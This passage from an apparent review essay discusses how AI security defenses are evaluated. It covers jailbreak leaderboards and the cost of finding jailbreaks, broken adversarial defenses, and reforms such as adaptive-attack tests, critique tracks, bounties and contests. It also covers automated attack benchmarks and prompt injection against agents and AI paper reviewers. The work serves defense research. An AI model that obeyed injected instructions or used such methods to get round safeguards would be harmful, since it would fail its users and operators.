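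Even within the leaderboard's own set of attacks, a score of zero does not rule out working jailbreaks. The building blocks allow more than $10^8$ combinations. If 0.3% of them worked, an attacker would have at least 300,000 jailbreaks to find, but a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

### Average cases and worst cases

In response to claims of progress, Rando and colleagues accept that the average attempt may now fail more often, but they think resistance to the strongest attack has barely improved. The low leaderboard scores fit this description well, because random combinations measure something like the average case.

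UK AISI's times are harder to dismiss. Its experts were looking for a jailbreak that worked across many requests, rather than sampling ordinary attempts, and finding one took over 40 times as long on the second system. Security researchers often define security by the resources an attack requires. For example, people trust a good cipher because trying every key would take impossibly long, even though it would eventually work. The second system is more secure by this definition, but if worst-case security means that no successful attack exists, both systems fail and nothing has improved.

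By that standard there has been progress, though not nearly enough. At $200 an hour for an expert's time, the first break cost about $33 and the second about $1,400. The higher cost could stop a casual user but not a criminal group. Once somebody publishes the jailbreak, the next attacker pays almost nothing until the company fixes it. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards can still delay dangerous uses long enough for society to prepare, and such a delay is valuable even if every system eventually fails.

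Rando and colleagues also object that researchers can't reproduce results on closed systems that keep changing, and the evidence supports this objection. After Zou and colleagues published their 2023 attack, some companies' models became resistant to it. Schwinn and colleagues note that outsiders still can't tell whether the models themselves improved or the companies added a filter. The difference matters because an attacker may get around a filter and reach a model that is as vulnerable as before.

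OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 alone responded safely 94.3% of the time to biology prompts with the most severe risks, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, though it wrongly refused far fewer harmless requests. OpenAI relies on separate monitors to catch much of what the model lets through. Customers see only the combined result, so they could not have discovered that the model's own safeguards had become slightly weaker.

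Schwinn and colleagues want academics to concentrate on open models, which would avoid these problems. But academics would then be studying the systems that companies can protect least, because account bans can't stop someone who has downloaded a model, and that person can remove any filter.

### Which parts are repeating

The 12 language-model defenses failed for much the same reason as the image defenses had, which is strong evidence that weak tests of defenses have returned. Some newer papers test more carefully, so this may be changing.

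The evidence for a surplus of similar attacks is reasonable but less direct, and consists mainly of the many variants of the 2023 attack and Rando's complaint about them. The leaderboard suggests that this large literature has some use, since old ideas from it exposed serious weaknesses in two leading models. It also suggests that another version of an existing attack adds little, because Timm and colleagues took the general idea behind each attack and wrote their own prompts, expecting companies to have blocked the published wording.

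The claim that the field has made no progress on the problem itself has the weakest support. UK AISI's comparison, despite its limits, is evidence that at least one company made biological misuse considerably harder. The claim is better supported if it refers only to published defenses, or to the goal of a model that no attacker can break.

The best defensive work may also be happening inside companies. Timm and colleagues say that the basic methods are public and that several developers already use them, but some details remain secret. OpenAI, for example, published a summary of its safeguards report and kept the full version internal, partly because it contained information that could help attackers. Although this is a sensible precaution, it prevents other researchers from building on the work or checking whether its tests were strong enough.

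Counts of published papers will therefore leave out some of the most effective defenses and some of their failures. Rando and Carlini have both moved to Anthropic since the 2025 version of their position paper, so they are now better placed to see these defenses and failures.

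## Proposed reforms

Zhang asked for better incentives for defense research but acknowledged that he had not specified how to create them. Other researchers have proposed specific reforms, some of which have been tried. Most of these reforms would make weak defenses harder to publish or more rewarding to expose. Few would make good defenses easier to publish, which is what Zhang mainly wants.

### Requiring code and adaptive tests

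A conference could accept a defense paper only if the developers release working code and report the results of an adaptive attack. Developers can now run a weak attack, report high robustness and expect few people to check it. If their code had to be public, they would have more reason to look for mistakes before publishing.

The 2019 guidelines recommended both but were not binding. USENIX Security went further in 2025 with an open-science policy, under which authors are expected to share their code and data or explain why they can't. Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, reviewers may still ignore the code.

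Public code often doesn't run. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) needed working defenses for *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether AI agents can break them. They searched nearly all the papers posted on arXiv over ten years and selected 211 varied defenses with public code. They got only 46 (about 22%) to work and gave up on most of the others after a few hours. The usual causes were outdated software and missing instructions, which don't mean that the papers were wrong. A rule on releasing code would therefore do more good if it required a script that reproduces the main result, along with the exact software versions the script needs.

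Reviewers would still rarely have time to run the script, so most of the benefit would come after publication. The symposium's reviewers accepted the Sabre paper even though its public code was incomplete, but Carlini was able to break the defense in an hour or two because the code was public.

A more serious weakness of a rule requiring adaptive tests is that a weak test could satisfy it. Most of the 13 defenses that Tramer and colleagues broke already had an adaptive test, but the tests were too weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for language-model agents, says it left an automated adaptive attack out of its reported adaptive tests because the attack hardly succeeded more often than the benchmark's original attacks. That was a sensible decision, but reporting the attack would have satisfied a rule that only asked for an adaptive test.

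### Testing the attack

An attack can fail because the defense works or because the attack is too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test to detect weak attacks. It runs the same attack on a copy of the model, changed slightly to guarantee that an adversarial example exists. If the attack doesn't find one, its failure on the original model is little evidence that the defense works.

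For an ordinary image classifier, the test works like this:

1. Take a test image $x$ and keep every layer of the defended network except the last. These layers turn an image into a list of numbers, $f^*(x)$, from which the last layer chooses a label.
2. Make many random altered versions of $x$. Some stay well inside the permitted change. If the limit is 8, for example, they might change no pixel value by more than 6. The others go exactly to the limit.
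3. Train a new last layer, $g$, to output 0 for $x$ and the slightly altered versions, and 1 for the versions at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Join the old layers to the new one. The resulting model is $h(x') = g(f^*(x'))$.
5. Run the developer's attack on $h$, starting from $x$, and record whether it finds a permitted image for which $h$ outputs 1.
6. Repeat this for many images. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

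If $x_b$ is any of the versions at the limit $\epsilon$, the training in step 3 ensures that

$$h(x)=0, \qquad h(x_b)=1, \qquad \max_i |x_{b,i}-x_i| = \epsilon$$

Every $x_b$ is an adversarial example within the permitted change, so a good attack should find one nearly every time. Zimmermann and colleagues required a score of at least 0.95.

The test can be too easy. To check for this, researchers also try random changes, about as many as the attack's queries to the model. If random guessing does almost as well as the attack, a high score means little. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test, making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then comparing the attack with random guessing.

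Defenses with a detector need two tests. The attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts in one test, and one that it flags in the other. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one test.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, several of which Tramer and colleagues had also studied. The attacks used in the original evaluations failed the test for 11 of the defenses. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and the test led to attacks that broke the other two.

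One was a defense by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack on it scored 0.04, and the evaluation code had let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, which raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defense's robust accuracy from about 60% to at most 1%. The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

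Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the attack was designed to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test did not expose this flaw because its specially built model always labels the starting image correctly. The test for the other defense was too easy because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

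Four of the attacks that did break defenses also scored below 0.95, which suggests that even better attacks may exist. The breaks are still valid, because finding adversarial examples is enough to show that a defense fails.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a mathematical theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reviewer can reject a proof because it contains an error, without showing that the theorem is false, but critics of a defense usually have to break it before anyone takes their objection seriously. A low score on their test would let a reviewer reject the evaluation without spending weeks on a new attack. Developers would then have a reason to strengthen their own attack before submitting.

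All 13 defenses were weaker than their developers had claimed, so the study can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. Developers also choose how hard to make the test, and a defense with an unusual last layer needs its own version of the test. Like the 2019 checklist, the test could become a formality. Still, it found two broken defenses that nobody had questioned, which is better evidence than most proposed reforms have. The planted secret key that Schwinn and colleagues discuss applies the same idea to language models.

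### Narrower and clearer claims

Carlini complained in 2020 that reviewers rejected defenses that dealt with only a limited attacker. If reviewers accepted such papers, developers would have less reason to exaggerate, and a modest defense that works could earn credit. Few other reforms would directly help the defense researchers Zhang is worried about.

DARPA tried something similar in GARD, but its summary of the program doesn't show whether this produced sounder claims.

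Developers might choose an attacker to suit their defense. The ensemble diversity paper could truthfully have claimed 48% accuracy against an attacker limited to ten short steps, but real attackers don't have to stop at ten. A company can, however, limit how many similar images one account may send, so a narrow claim about the query monitor that Eykholt and colleagues tested could still be useful. Reviewers would have to ask what keeps the attacker within the stated limits.

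A claim also has to be precise enough for someone to prove it wrong. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) recalls Carlini's criticism of InstaHide, a method for training models on private data. InstaHide's developers called it private without defining the term, so Carlini argued that nobody could write a paper claiming to break it. InstaHide still won second place in the Bell Labs Prize.

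Papers could also state whether they aim to protect real systems or to understand why models fail. A study of pixel changes within 8/255 could then be a good scientific paper without claiming to stop real attackers. If a paper claimed to improve security, reviewers could ask who would attack the system, what the attack would cost and whether a company could afford the defense.

The statement would be easy to write, but an author could give "understanding" as the aim to avoid hard questions about real attackers and still promise security in the paper's abstract. The statement would help only if reviewers judged the two kinds of paper differently and objected when a paper's claims did not match its stated aim.

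### Credit for finding errors

Researchers usually don't regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, as Carlini and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench*. To give critics more credit, Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to publish critiques of earlier papers in a separate track as prestigious as the main one.

They point out that the large conferences generally have no procedure for attaching a correction to a published paper, and can't force authors to withdraw one. Critics therefore turn to blogs, social media and preprints, where independent experts may never check what they say. Even a reviewed critique can attract little notice. A reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples, published in the online journal Distill in 2019, has 2% as many citations as the original. Replies usually get fewer citations than the work they answer, but with a gap this large,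 few researchers would write one for the credit.

Critics can already submit to the main track, but reviewers there may not care about the paper being criticized, or may have ties to the researchers behind it. A separate track could require reviewers to check whether the original researchers had a chance to respond, and could drop anonymity where the evidence includes a public exchange. The conference would also link the critique to the original paper, so that anyone who looked up a broken defense would also find the critique.

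NeurIPS has tried to change publication incentives before. In 2021, its organizers created a track for datasets and benchmarks because they thought researchers had too little incentive to publish them.

Several groups have tried milder versions of the proposal. ICLR 2018 held a challenge to reproduce papers, which later grew into its own conference. In 2020, workshops at ICML and NeurIPS invited researchers to correct their own earlier papers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* welcomes reproducibility studies and gives them a special certification. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these efforts are less visible than the main conferences and mostly check whether results can be reproduced. Such checks would miss many bad defenses, because a defense that looks robust against a weak attack will look robust again when someone reruns that attack.

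Critiques can also be wrong. One group reported that the defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. A false critique approved by a conference could seriously harm a researcher. To guard against this, Schaeffer and colleagues propose strict review and replies from the original researchers, perhaps over several rounds, which would mean more work for everyone involved.

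The proposed standards would judge a critique partly by how influential the original paper was and how much the critique changes the field's understanding, which might also exclude the breaks that most need a place to be published. Carlini's breaks of AI-Guardian and Sabre might meet neither standard, since each concerned one defense and taught researchers little. A short, checked notice attached to the defense paper would serve users better than a full paper. It would earn less credit but take less time to write.

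Prizes could reward researchers for testing defenses without requiring a paper. Carlini's offer of a dinner for breaking the next defense at a security conference is a small example. But a prize only for breaks gives nothing to someone who spends three weeks confirming that a defense works. Sponsors could pay for every competent test, whatever the result, though someone would then have to decide which tests were competent.

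With registered reports, reviewers judge a plan before the experiments begin, and the publisher agrees to accept the paper whatever the results are. A developer whose defense failed under a stronger attack would still have a publication, so they would have much less reason to stop testing after a weak attack. A NeurIPS workshop tried a version of this for machine learning in 2020.

Registered reports suit experiments that researchers can specify in advance, but a good adaptive attack is hard to specify that way. An attacker who has to follow a plan written months earlier can't respond to what the defense turns out to do. The plan could instead fix the effort, for example two weeks of work by someone outside the team, and require the developers to report the lowest accuracy found. Registered reports would also require reviewers to look at each paper twice.

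### Outside testers, contests and bounties

GARD and TrojAI paid people to test other teams' work, and a conference or funder could do the same for published defenses. If ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each receive 75 defense papers a year, the middle of Carlini's 2020 estimate, and accept a quarter of them, they publish about 56 defenses. At two to three weeks of expert work per defense, testing them all would take 112 to 168 weeks, or about three people working full time for a year. The number of papers has probably grown since 2020, and a dispute like the one over Sabre could take months, but the cost would still be small next to the $10 million the Pentagon requested for GARD's last funded year.

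Contests are another way to find testers. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain organized a competition at NeurIPS in which some teams submitted attacks and others defenses. The organizers ran the attacks against the defenses and ranked both. This gave developers a reason to care about attacks they had not chosen. But the attackers did not know which defenses they would face, so the tests, though independent, were not adaptive. The random resizing and padding method of Xie and colleagues came second among the defenses, and Athalye and colleagues broke it within months.

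The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, which another Google-led group announced in 2018, removed the limit on how much an attacker could change an image. This addressed the complaint that tiny pixel changes had little to do with real attackers. A model had to distinguish birds from bicycles, and an attacker could submit any picture that people would clearly recognize as one or the other. The model could decline to classify unclear pictures, but it had to get every clear one right, and a single confident mistake defeated it. This was an extremely high standard for defenders, and the contest evidently did not produce a replacement for adversarial training.

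Recent contests have focused on language models. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes one with 50 agents, which used models from ten laboratories to do jobs such as sales and customer support. Over a month, participants made more than 2 million attempts to get the agents to violate their policies, and succeeded with every agent. When every agent fails, organizers can't compare defenses by whether an agent failed, so they also need to compare success rates or the effort each attack took.

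Contests can also show defenders where to concentrate. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that instructions hidden in material such as websites and emails worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. A developer who tested only direct attacks would have missed the more successful kind.

AI companies also pay bounties to people who find universal jailbreaks, which rewards them without requiring a paper. But companies often require finders to keep the details secret, so other researchers can't learn from those details. Contests and bounties mostly pay attackers. Defenders learn what to fix from the results, but a career in defense research doesn't become more attractive.

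### Automated attacks

Adaptive tests would take much less work if an automated attacker could read a defense's code and design an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how close AI agents are to doing this for image classifiers. An agent gets the defense's code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each one. It may also get the defense's paper, although this didn't help in early experiments. The agent must then alter the images to fool the model. *AutoAdvExBench* suggests counting an attack as successful if the model's accuracy falls below half its original value.

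The benchmark has 75 defenses. Carlini and colleagues took 51 from the code of 46 research papers. The other 24 come from Google's self-study course for people learning to test defenses, which contains published defenses rewritten to be simple and easy to analyze. The latest scores in the ICML version, from Carlini and colleagues, are:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
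|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The gap between the columns is informative because the exercises are also real defenses, only with cleaner code. An earlier version of the paper shows at which stages the best single agent failed. The agent converted 31 of the 51 research defenses into a form it could use, computed gradients for 22, and succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. A rule requiring clean, working code would therefore help automated attackers as well as human ones.

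In that version, an attempt on one defense cost $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. At $4 each, testing 225 submissions, 75 for each of three conferences, would cost $900. The strongest combination of agents would cost more, but probably still far less than paying an expert for weeks of work.

A conference could use such an attack to screen submissions. If it produces images that fool the defense within the stated limit, anyone can check them, and reviewers can ask the developers to explain the result. Reviewers learn little if the attack fails, because even the strongest combination failed on 63% of the research defenses. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack in the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against a defense, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version of it.

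Similar tests exist for language models. *AutoDojo* (2026) applies automated adaptive attacks to ten defenses against prompt injection. With an agent based on GPT-4o mini, five of these defenses had kept the success rate of a fixed attack close to zero. The adaptive attack succeeded much more often against four of them, but not against the fifth, Progent, which checks an agent's actions against rules. This result supports Progent better than the weak test by Narisetty and colleagues does. But the same attack added little in the *APEX* experiments, so its strength depends on the model and the defense. A standard automated attack could also become another fixed test that developers learn to pass.

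*Claudini* reports that AI agents improved on published attacks against language models in 2026, mostly by recombining them. It calls for testing new defenses against attacks developed by AI agents as a minimum.

If a program can combine known attacks overnight, a paper that does the same by hand is worth less. Zhang already doubted the value of one more attack in well-studied areas, and automation strengthens his argument. Reviewers could ask whether an automated search would have found the attack. If so, the researchers could add the method to a shared tool for testing defenses and write papers only about new kinds of failure. Attack papers would still be valuable if they explained why a defense fails or studied a system that existing programs can't test.

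This reform would probably reduce the number of similar attack papers, but it could also make defenses harder to publish. Reviewers could keep asking for more automated attacks, and a small team might never satisfy them. A fixed attack budget would help, with developers reporting how accuracy falls as the attacker uses more of it.

Whether automation favors rich groups depends on what reviewers demand. A student can afford an automated attack that costs a few dollars per defense, and it would make up for some of the expertise the student lacks. Strong tests cost more. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), one language model attacked another and changed its approach after each response. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first round counted and 7.9–16.8% when the attacker had 15 rounds. Combining three attacker models tripled the budget and found 1.7 to 2.2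 times as many different successful inputs as the best model alone, so each one cost about 36% to 76% more.

A group with more money can pay for more attacks, whether to break other people's defenses or to strengthen its own. Developers of commercial models can also attack with versions that outsiders can't use, such as models without safety training. Conferences could reduce this inequality by running the same test on every submission at their own expense.

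### Whether reviewers have time

Nearly all of these reforms would require more work from reviewers, who are already short of time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that ICLR submissions grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT appeared and 59% a year afterwards, which cuts the doubling time from about three years to about 18 months. The faster growth adds to reviewers' workload even if ChatGPT did not cause all of it.

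AI systems can now write whole papers, and Wang and colleagues describe one that produced 166. In 282 reviews of 140 of these papers, the average score was 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, and only 11.4% of the papers averaged at least 6. Insufficient experimental evidence was a major weakness, which is worrying for defense research, where thin evidence can look impressive. If a system could write a plausible defense paper in a day, an expert might still need weeks to show that the defense fails.

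Conferences have started to use AI for reviewing. For its 2026 meeting, the large AI conference AAAI gave a clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review. It produced the reviews in less than 24 hours. They gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace human reviewers. Survey respondents often preferred them to the human reviews on technical accuracy.

AI reviewers could search defense papers for the known warning signs of a faulty attack, such as accuracy that rises under attack. A person would still have to confirm each problem, but this would be quicker than searching every paper. Such checks might have caught the errors in Sabre and AI-Guardian, but probably not the subtler mistake in asymmetrical adversarial training.

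AI reviewers are also open to attack. Researchers have found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts, a form of prompt injection. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments in which authors could raise an AI reviewer's scores without improving the evidence. A conference that relied on AI to judge defenses would need to protect its AI reviewers from this kind of manipulation.

Other recent rules are meant to improve human reviews. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a rule that lets organizers reject papers by authors who write poor reviews, though they say organizers seldom enforce it. ICML introduced a policy for 2026 in which authors rank their own submissions. Neither rule helps diligent reviewers who don't know how to test a defense.

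Trials have shown that people can detect weak attacks and break defenses automatically, but they have not shown that any reform leads to more good defenses. Zhang was therefore right to be cautious about naming a remedy. A conference could learn more by running a randomized trial, as ICLR did with its reviews in 2025. In that trial, an AI system suggested improvements to 18,946 of 44,831 reviews, and reviewers revised 5,031 of those that received suggestions.

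A similar trial could require the test by Zimmermann and colleagues for a random half of defense submissions. Outside experts would later attack the accepted papers from both halves without knowing which half each paper came from. If three conferences pooled their results and had about 28 accepted defenses in each half, the trial would probably detect a fall in the share of broken defenses from 80% to 50%, but it could easily miss a smaller improvement. The organizers should also count how many sound defenses each half produced, because a rule that only reduced the number of accepted papers would worsen the shortage Zhang describes.
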